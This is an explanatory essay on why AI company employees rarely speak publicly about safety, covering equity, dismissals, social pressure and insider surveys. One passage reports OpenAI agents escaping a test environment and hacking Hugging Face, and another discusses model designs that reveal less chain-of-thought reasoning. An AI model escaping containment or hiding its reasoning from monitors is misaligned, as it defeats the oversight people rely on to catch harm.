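The best evidence from outside AI comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether US companies accused of misreporting their finances had given more stock options to ordinary staff, as opposed to top executives. Ordinary staff often notice false accounts before outsiders do, and exposure usually lowers the share price. Options would therefore give staff a reason to stay silent, and dishonest managers a reason to grant more of them.

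The researchers found that companies granted more options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting than similar companies did over the same period, and more than they themselves granted in years without violations. The second comparison rules out the explanation that some companies are always generous with options and careless with their accounts. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face allegations from a whistleblower.

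The study does not rule out other explanations. Nobody assigned the options at random, and a company that inflates its profits may also be growing fast, hiring heavily and trading at a high share price, any of which could lead it to grant more options for innocent reasons. The study was also limited to misconduct that somebody eventually alleged. If options sometimes kept a fraud hidden for good, the study would count that company as honest and understate the effect.

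The result may not apply directly to AI companies. False accounts are illegal, and an employee who finds them knows roughly what the offence is and which regulator to tell. An AI researcher may be worried about something that breaks no law and that colleagues interpret differently, so stock options may have less to do with their silence. But the sums at AI companies are far larger than ordinary staff in most industries ever receive. The study is also not evidence that AI companies grant equity to keep people quiet, since they compete fiercely for researchers and would have to pay in equity anyway.

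### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's employees spoke publicly, under their own names and almost unanimously, when their employer's future was in danger. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Altman was back in charge in less than a week.

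OpenAI employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return. They were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that would value the company at about $86 billion. Investors were unlikely to pay that price for a company that had lost its chief executive and was about to lose its staff. After Altman came back, the sale went ahead.

But loyalty could also explain why employees signed the letter. Many admired Altman, had worked intensely together for years, and had heard almost nothing from the board to justify the dismissal. The signatories accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission, and some surely believed it. Sutskever signed even though he had voted to remove Altman, and he publicly expressed regret for his part in it. As more employees signed, those who hadn't also became more conspicuous.

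If employees signed for money, those with little equity would be expected to sign less often, while if they signed out of loyalty, length of service or closeness to Altman would be expected to matter more. Outsiders cannot easily test this, because how much each person had hoped to sell is private and more than nine in ten employees signed, which leaves too few refusals to compare. Even new staff with nothing to sell had a financial reason to sign, since their unvested equity would be worth little if the company collapsed.

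The letter is evidence against the idea that employees were afraid of publicity as such, since it told the board, which was legally in charge of OpenAI, that it was not competent to oversee the company. Signing was easier because money, loyalty and the opinion of colleagues all favoured it, and Microsoft's offer reduced the risk. An employee who criticises the company's safety record usually does so against their own financial interest, and often against the opinion of their colleagues.

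### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up equity to speak. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. Both companies were preparing to list their shares at the time (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

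Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any equity vested. If he had waited two more months, he could have kept a first instalment. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he said the financial cost barely affected his decision. Nobody has published the size of his grant, so his sacrifice is hard to compare with that of Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

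Forfeiting his equity made Coxon more credible because people often suspect that warnings about dangerous superhuman machines from inside AI companies are a way to advertise the product. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone who did not believe the warning would have had little reason to give up the equity. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Those researchers may have been just as sincere, but their financial sacrifice was less visible.

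Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, which on balance makes his criticism of the company more believable, because he put that money at risk by speaking. Accusing OpenAI by name gave it a motive to exclude him from its next share sale, and the shares had no public market where he could sell them instead. The evidence of his sincerity is not perfect, since he could also profit if his warnings convinced investors of the technology's power.

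He could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. The forfeit is therefore evidence that he believed his forecast, but it adds little to what outsiders know about events inside the company.

It also does not explain why so many people read him. Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, before Axios published the details of his equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Leike's resignation post, for example, drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the public had already turned against data centres, and cautions that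 a large audience is not evidence that a claim is credible.

Coxon's case shows that money does not keep everyone quiet, but he had unusually little Anthropic equity at stake, since after four months there none of his shares had vested. A colleague with four years of service and several million dollars in equity awaiting the listing faced a harder choice. Still, several Anthropic researchers who kept their jobs agreed with him in public, which is difficult to explain if equity was the main reason people stayed quiet.

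His resignation may also have affected other people's money. Altman gave growing concern about safety as the main reason for not listing OpenAI in 2026, and Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* linked the decision to Coxon's thread. The newspaper acknowledged that he might only have prompted the company to announce a delay it had already planned. That seems more likely, because Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* had already mentioned reports of a move to 2027 and said OpenAI's chief financial officer favoured the delay. Still, an OpenAI employee hoping to sell shares that autumn might have blamed Coxon, and a colleague considering a similar post could have noticed the blame.

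### Whether wealth frees people to speak

Equity may also make employees more willing to speak once they have sold it. A researcher who has sold $5 million of shares can afford a lawyer, live for years without a salary, and ignore what future employers think. On this view, employees are most cautious while their wealth is in shares they cannot yet sell, and a stock market listing should make them bolder.

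Some people's careers fit this explanation. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer already in his seventies, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The researchers who resigned after their stock had presumably vested also fit it. Money may have delayed their criticism without preventing it. A delay can still do harm, because a warning about a model is much less useful a year after the model's release.

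Anthropic's listing will test this explanation on thousands of people. An employee with the reported average holding of $44 million could have sold $4.4 million of shares on the first day and could sell another $15.4 million after the company publishes its annual results. Most employees hold less, but many of them could live for years on a tenth of their holding. Employees can sell more shares through 2027, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the schedule covers former as well as current employees. Someone who resigns to speak should therefore still be able to sell their vested shares.

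The change may be only modest. An employee who sells 45% of their shares still holds 55%, unvested equity still depends on staying, and the company can grant more. People also get used to larger sums, and someone who would once have felt secure with $2 million may find it hard to give up $20 million. Giving the money away does not necessarily remove the incentive either. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and an employee with similar plans could reason that a fall in the share price would leave less money for good causes.

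A public market can also make it harder for employees who know of safety problems to sell their shares. Mint reported that after the early opportunities to sell, most Anthropic staff must use trading plans that fix their sales in advance. US rules protect such a plan only if the employee had no important inside information when making it. A researcher who knows of a serious, unpublished safety failure may therefore be unable to set up a protected plan. They risk an accusation of insider trading if they sell before disclosing the failure, and may have to sell at a lower price if they disclose it first.

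## The explanation from dismissal and career damage

AI companies don't publish the odds of being dismissed for speaking publicly about safety, so employees judge the risk from what happened to colleagues who spoke. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at once. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

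Fear of dismissal can explain a silence that exit papers cannot, because it affects people who still work at the company.

### How one dismissal can silence many

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for raising a concern. They usually cite a breach of policy, often the policy on confidential information, and colleagues can't check this because the evidence is confidential too. The company may have punished the person for speaking, or the person may have broken a rule that colleagues could also be breaking without knowing it. A cautious employee will say less in either case, so even a justified dismissal can frighten people if the company doesn't explain it.

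Safety staff are especially exposed to dismissal and career damage because their work can involve talking to outsiders, which an engineer who trains models may never need to do. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to decide many times a week how much to say, and may not know whether a manager's spoken approval is enough.

Suppose an employee with $3 million in unvested equity thinks that a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 1% chance of dismissal. The expected loss of equity is $30,000. If a colleague's dismissal raises the estimate to 10%, the expected loss becomes $300,000, though nobody has threatened this employee. Everyone in a similar job who hears the news may raise their estimate too.

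Clearer rules would reduce the effect. When Anthropic agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give the evaluator METR "employee-like access", it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes this arrangement alongside the OpenAI dismissals. Anthropic's staff can still misjudge a borderline case, but they know they may not share model architectures.

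### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dispute grew out of two pieces of work involving outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate and made Tomek Korbak the main technical contact for the investigation. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

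Mikita Balesni, meanwhile, was trying to keep the models' reasoning readable. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, employees of several AI companies discussed designs that would reason for longer and write less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

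On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of them had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal was first to report the dismissals, on 1 October.

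Each of the three has described what OpenAI told them:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI did not say which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
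| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked for the access to be removed, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak and Balesni add that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley.

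Wang's case is the hardest to follow. OpenAI had originally given her access to the inbox for recruiting. Its first statement, which Engadget quotes, accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but the spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. OpenAI may have objected to how she used what she read, but she says she didn't share the contents with anyone.

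All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. In their letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that they had no motive to leak, since the article undermined their attempt to agree limits with other companies. This is plausible, though publicity can also pressure a company to accept limits.

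The letter went to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's safety committee. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked on it. They argued that if behaviour that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone at the company "is left guessing where the line is". They warned that the abruptness of the dismissals, the publicity and the rumours inside the company were making former colleagues afraid to speak. One rumour was about a memo to the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

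They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also asked it to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions "were about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the researchers about monitoring and outside evaluators. KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator.

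OpenAI described a "pattern of misconduct" to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) but gave no specifics and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It may have good reasons, since the details could reveal the secret it wants to protect or invite a defamation claim. But outsiders have only its word, and Korbak says that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing either.

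The researchers haven't proved their case. They have not published the approvals they describe, and Signal may have deleted messages that could have shown whether they leaked information to Greenblatt.

The company's motive is also uncertain. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later sounded less sure, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

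That is plausible. OpenAI was looking for a leaker after a difficult summer, and found that staff had been exchanging disappearing messages with its main suspect. Its leaders could have lost trust in the researchers without wanting to punish them for their views, even if they were wrong about the leak. Whatever the leaders' motive, colleagues would have had just as much reason to stop talking to evaluators.

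The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. The researchers' suspicions would look stronger if many people used Signal for work and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would look stronger if the company had dismissed people with no role in safety for the same conduct.

### Developments since mid-October

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of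 13 November. Such a letter can't compel an answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The researchers do not appear to have sued.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, not on laws against retaliation. The case could still matter to employees if it reveals documents about how managers handled internal warnings. The House letter, citing The New York Times, says two employees told executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring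 its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to carry out two assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of Altman's September promise to treat evaluators much like employees.

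The agreements also limit what staff can tell the evaluators. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules give authorised staff some of the clarity the letter asked for, but an employee who fears dismissal may not want a record of the conversation. Wang has said she worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". By early December Apollo's head of research was publicly accusing OpenAI of withholding promised access, and OpenAI's research chief said he had misrepresented the access the company planned to give.

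The public evidence of how colleagues reacted comes mainly from the researchers themselves. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but people who are afraid are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. OpenAI and Anthropic employees still gave warnings to Axios in November, but anonymously, so the dismissals may have led some people to hide their identity rather than stay silent.

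### Earlier disputes

OpenAI had previously dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak in April 2024, after an internal investigation. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company had cited this memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

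Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. This is another possible motive for his dismissal, but there is no evidence that it influenced the decision. Leike and Kokotajlo apparently didn't sign either, and both later resigned.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. It did not accuse her of breaking the rules on confidential information, so her case doesn't make those rules less clear. But colleagues who knew only that she had objected and then lost her job could still conclude that objecting was risky.

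In late 2020, managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's research team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for complying and said that she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru said that it had fired her. Google also said that the paper had not met its publication standards.

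### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Under at-will employment, a company can lawfully dismiss someone for a foolish or unfair reason unless a law or contract forbids it, so an employee gains little by showing that the company overreacted. They have to show that a law or contract protected what they said and that the company dismissed them for saying it.

A company can also have more than one motive for a dismissal. For example, it might find ten employees using an unapproved messaging app, warn nine of them and dismiss the tenth, who has often criticised its safety record. All ten broke the rule, but the criticism may explain why only one was dismissed. The dismissed employee can show this only by finding out how the company treated the other nine, and the company holds those records.

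Timing is often the best evidence of retaliation an employee has, but it is weak for someone who speaks frequently. Korbak, Balesni and Wang posted about safety so regularly that almost any date OpenAI chose for dismissing them would have followed a recent post. Timing is stronger evidence in the case of the executive, who lost her job within weeks of a particular objection, though it can't rule out the misconduct that OpenAI alleged.

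The outcome of a retaliation case may depend on who has to prove what. In many US employment cases, the employee first presents evidence that suggests retaliation, and the company then gives a lawful reason for its decision. The employee must persuade the court that this reason is false or a cover for retaliation, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Some whistleblower laws, including California's, are more favourable to employees. Once an employee proves that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show that it would have dismissed them anyway.

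Retaliation is also hard to prove because witnesses often still work for the company and have their own jobs to protect. A settlement may keep the evidence private, so colleagues never learn who was right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a warning to everyone who remains. Even employees who don't believe the executive's account can see how hard it would be to prove a similar one.

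### Damage short of dismissal

A company can make a researcher's job worse without firing them, by moving them to a less important project, restricting their access to models or refusing to let them publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's culture had a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that its communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Limits on publishing could damage a career, since researchers build their reputations on published work. Kokotajlo was describing a general change rather than the punishment of a particular person, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

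An investigation can also deter people who keep their jobs. OpenAI's security team interviewed employees besides the three during its search for the leaker. Someone who has been interviewed may avoid outside contacts afterwards, even if the company finds no wrongdoing.

There is even less evidence about promotions. A manager who passes over a critic can cite poor performance or a lack of vacancies, and the employee may never learn the real reason. Many insiders expect subtle reprisals like this, but that doesn't show how often they happen.

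Claims of blacklisting are similarly hard to test, because AI companies wouldn't need a shared list. The field is small, and a hiring manager can call an applicant's former colleague. The best-known critics have found other work. Gebru founded a research institute, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund, and METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI's investigators had reportedly suspected him of leaking. None of these jobs is at a leading AI company, so they don't show whether such a company would have hired these critics. Well-known people may also have opportunities that an ordinary engineer wouldn't have.

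### Whether a few cases make a pattern

Critics of this explanation can fairly object that a few disputed dismissals don't show that AI companies retaliate. Large companies dismiss people every year, and some of those people will have criticised the company. Suppose a company dismisses four of its 400 outspoken employees and 40 of its 4,000 others, which is 1% of each group. Journalists might write only about the four outspoken employees, and readers would wrongly conclude that speaking out made dismissal more likely.

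To establish retaliation, outsiders would need to compare how often companies dismissed critics and similar colleagues, and how they punished each group for similar breaches. No AI company has published this data. The known cases also differ a lot. They include alleged leaks, alleged discrimination and a disputed resignation, and most come from one company.

OpenAI also appears to tolerate a good deal of public criticism. Korbak and colleagues note that 394 of its employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for slower AI development. Signing with many others is safer than speaking alone, but so many employees would probably not have signed if the company routinely dismissed people for such opinions.

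The objection weakens the claim that companies retaliate more than it weakens the claim that employees are afraid. Fear depends on what employees believe, and one colleague's unexplained dismissal may affect them more than a low average rate. A researcher working with METR would also care little about the company-wide rate and would look instead at what happened to Korbak, who had the same sort of job.

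Fear of dismissal should be greatest among employees who handle sensitive information and deal with outsiders, since the alleged leaks in 2024 and 2026 both involved such contacts. It explains less well why someone would not sign a petition or say that AI is dangerous. The October dismissals also can't explain silence that began years earlier, and they are weak evidence about Google DeepMind or Anthropic, where several researchers publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs.

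## The explanation from loyalty and social pressure

Employees usually tell a colleague about a worry long before they consider telling a reporter. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they usually raised a concern informally, often more than once, and then tried an official channel before approaching the media. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a similar finding that three-quarters of the people who won whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisation. If the first colleague shrugs or looks uncomfortable, the employee may drop the subject without thinking about contracts or dismissal.

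Social pressure may keep more employees quiet than legal threats do. Most employees rarely deal with the company's lawyers, but they see their teammates every day and want their respect. Social pressure also discourages remarks that break no rule. Nobody can sue an employee for asking at a meeting whether a launch is too early, but many people would hesitate to ask if their colleagues had spent months preparing it.

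### Loyalty to teammates and to the mission

Criticising a company's safety work often means criticising particular people. Suppose a researcher thinks a teammate cut a safety test short to meet a launch date. Outsiders would take a public complaint to be about the company, but everyone on the team would know whose test it was. If the teammate is a friend who had worked until midnight all week, the researcher would find it hard to expose them, even for the public's benefit.

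Employees can also be loyal to their company's mission. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. An employee who believes this may see staying silent as responsible, because a scandal that slows their employer down helps a more careless competitor. Legal protection would not change that employee's mind, since they are not afraid of anything the law could prevent.

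But loyalty to a mission can also make employees speak out, if they think the company's leaders are failing that mission. So loyalty should keep them quiet mainly where they still trust those leaders.

An employee who would accept the personal consequences of speaking publicly might still keep quiet to protect another organisation's work. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022, before its release. He found the model's safeguards trivially easy to defeat, and OpenAI's staff would not answer his questions, so he took his concerns to a board member. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme on the grounds that he had talked to people outside it. He had also begun to work with the evaluator METR. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he hosted, he says OpenAI told him that when it next reviewed METR's access, it would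 consider whether METR's collaborators could be trusted. Labenz understood this as a threat to METR.

### Fear of looking like a leaker or an alarmist

Employees who try to learn how to report a concern reveal that they may have one. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". According to AIWI, a former insider said managers automatically found out who had taken the internal whistleblowing training.

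People become more suspicious of each other when a company is looking for leaks. In February 2026, anonymous insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to identify possible leakers, a case that AIWI includes in a collection from AI and technology companies. The tool could search staff messages, emails and documents and compare them with news articles to find who had access to the leaked information. An innocent employee could come under suspicion just for having opened a document that contained this information, and colleagues who heard about it might become less candid with them.

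The fear of looking alarmist affects even people whom nobody suspects of leaking. Researchers often can't tell whether an odd result is dangerous, and one insider told AIWI that there was a risk of "escalating minor issues into major crises". Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said that a senior member of one company's safety staff rated doubt about their own judgement as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. If this is common, the people best placed to give a credible warning may be the slowest to speak up. Koch cautioned that the pattern might only reflect a small sample.

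An employee also risks more by raising a false alarm than by staying silent about a real danger. Colleagues will remember a false alarm and may take the employee's next warning less seriously, whereas usually nobody finds out that an employee who stayed silent knew about the danger.

Caution can be reasonable, as Labenz found. A couple of weeks after removing him, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and he saw that the company had better control measures than he had thought and was releasing a weaker model first to work out the problems. If he had gone to the press, he would have been partly wrong, though mostly because OpenAI had refused to tell him anything.

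### Shared friends, employers and secrets

Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. They tend to move among the same few organisations. Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Barnes went from OpenAI to METR. A teammate may therefore also be a friend or housemate, and may interview the employee for another job a few years later. Someone who falls out with colleagues over public criticism may not escape the quarrel by changing employer.

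The evidence for this part of the explanation is mostly anecdotal, and nobody appears to have counted how many employees of AI companies live with colleagues or have most of their friends in the industry. Friendships can also help people speak. Labenz asked friends who worked on AI safety whether his concerns were serious, and one suggested going to the board.

Losing colleagues' trust can also make it harder to do the job. Labenz mentions a former OpenAI employee who wrote that he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. In a company that secretive, a researcher depends on colleagues' willingness to share information. If colleagues stop inviting an outspoken safety researcher to meetings, the researcher keeps their salary and equity but learns about decisions too late to influence them.

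Koch reports, as hearsay, that secrecy and leaks at OpenAI make each other worse. Staff who can't find out what is happening may feel that going public is their only option, and the company then shares even less. Employees who never leaked anything also lose access to information, and may resent whoever they think was responsible.

### Ten worried colleagues

In pluralistic ignorance, people keep quiet because they wrongly believe that others don't share their view. For example, ten researchers preparing to launch a model might all privately think it is unsafe, and each would object if they knew that even one other person agreed. At the final meeting, they all wait for somebody else to speak. When nobody does, each concludes that the other nine are content, and the launch goes ahead.

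A little arithmetic shows how sensible people can end up here. Suppose that before the meeting, one of the researchers thinks it equally likely that all nine colleagues are worried and that none of them is. She assumes that a worried colleague would have a 20% chance of speaking up, independently of the others. If all nine were worried, the chance that none of them spoke would be:

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

If none of them were worried, they would certainly say nothing. After a silent meeting, her estimate of the chance that they share her worry should fall from 50% to:

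0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 1) ≈ 12%

But she was worried and didn't speak either. If she realised that her colleagues were as reluctant as she was, with perhaps a 2% chance each of speaking, she would expect nine worried people to all stay silent 83% of the time. Her estimate would then fall only to about 45%, because their silence would be weak evidence that they weren't worried. Her mistake is to assume that her colleagues are silent because they are content, even though she is silent out of caution.

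An anonymous vote before the meeting or a single objection would help these ten people. A letter with many signatures can have the same effect across a whole company. A law against retaliation would not help the ten, since none of them is afraid of the company.

Pluralistic ignorance is a poor explanation for silence about whether AI is dangerous in general. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, so a worried employee could hardly have felt alone. The explanation is more plausible for narrower questions, such as whether a particular test was good enough, because fewer people know the facts and those who do may not be allowed to discuss them widely. Employees might also know that their colleagues are worried but underestimate how many would support someone who voiced that worry in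 public.

### AIWI's surveys of insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed current and former insiders and surveyed them anonymously. Its first survey was still open in August 2025, when Koch described the early results on The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI had distributed a separate link for each company through its own network, then publicly invited responses.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
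|---|---|
| Had low confidence in their own ability to judge risks | About half |
| Did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had | 55% |
| Did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% |
| Had little or no confidence that government would understand or act on a report | 100% |
| Wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies | 100% |

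Koch did not say how many people responded, so "100%" could mean ten people or a hundred. The results mostly show that people don't know the procedures and don't trust the institutions, which can keep them quiet without pressure from colleagues.

Two survey comments are closer to direct evidence of social pressure. One is the remark about feeling uncomfortable asking about procedures. The other came from a respondent who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation such as dismissal. The comment doesn't show whether they expected these consequences to come from colleagues or from a manager who would write a worse performance review. Koch said the survey quotations he read out were rephrased, so the exact wording may not be the respondents' own.

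Because the respondents chose to take part, the percentages can be badly distorted. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 200 of them are afraid to speak up. If 20% of the frightened employees answer a survey and only 5% of the others do, the survey will get 40 responses from each group. Half the respondents will say they are afraid, although the true share is one in five. The error could also go the other way, because the most frightened employees might never open a link about whistleblowing. A survey like this can show that a fear exists and what it is like, but not how common it is.

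AIWI's finding that more than half of respondents had not heard of their company's whistleblowing policy may be more reliable. People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey probably know more about the subject than their colleagues, so awareness among other staff was probably lower still. Awareness may have improved since then, because Anthropic now has a public policy and OpenAI has revised its own.

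AIWI developed a later survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part, and the questions cover barriers to speaking up and how staff evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. To exclude impostors, AIWI uses controlled recruitment links, asks about details that only an insider would know, and looks for contradictory answers. These checks make it more likely that respondents are real employees, but they don't make the sample more representative. AIWI has promised a report but, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have published the results.

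### Testimony from named employees

In a resignation post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is one person's impression, though others have noticed a similar gap. Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (March 2024) described significant safety concerns that staff had shared privately with the people who wrote a government-commissioned report.

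If Coxon is right, fear of dismissal can't be the whole explanation, because executives are usually the ones who decide whom to dismiss. Wanting to sound sensible is a social motive, though an executive may also be thinking of customers and investors. Executives who sound calmer in public than in private could mislead junior staff as well as the public. An employee who reads a calm interview with the company's chief scientist, and never hears what the scientist says in private, may decide that their own fear is excessive.

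Two Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon almost immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote "Jacob is correct here" in the post where he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

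These posts are evidence against the idea that social pressure stops current employees from expressing alarm. But speaking was easier for Hubinger and Marks than it would have been for many others. Coxon had already spoken, so neither had to go first. They held senior positions in safety research at a company that openly discusses the dangers of AI, and neither accused a colleague of wrongdoing. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. An engineer who wanted to say that a particular team had ignored a particular warning would find less support.

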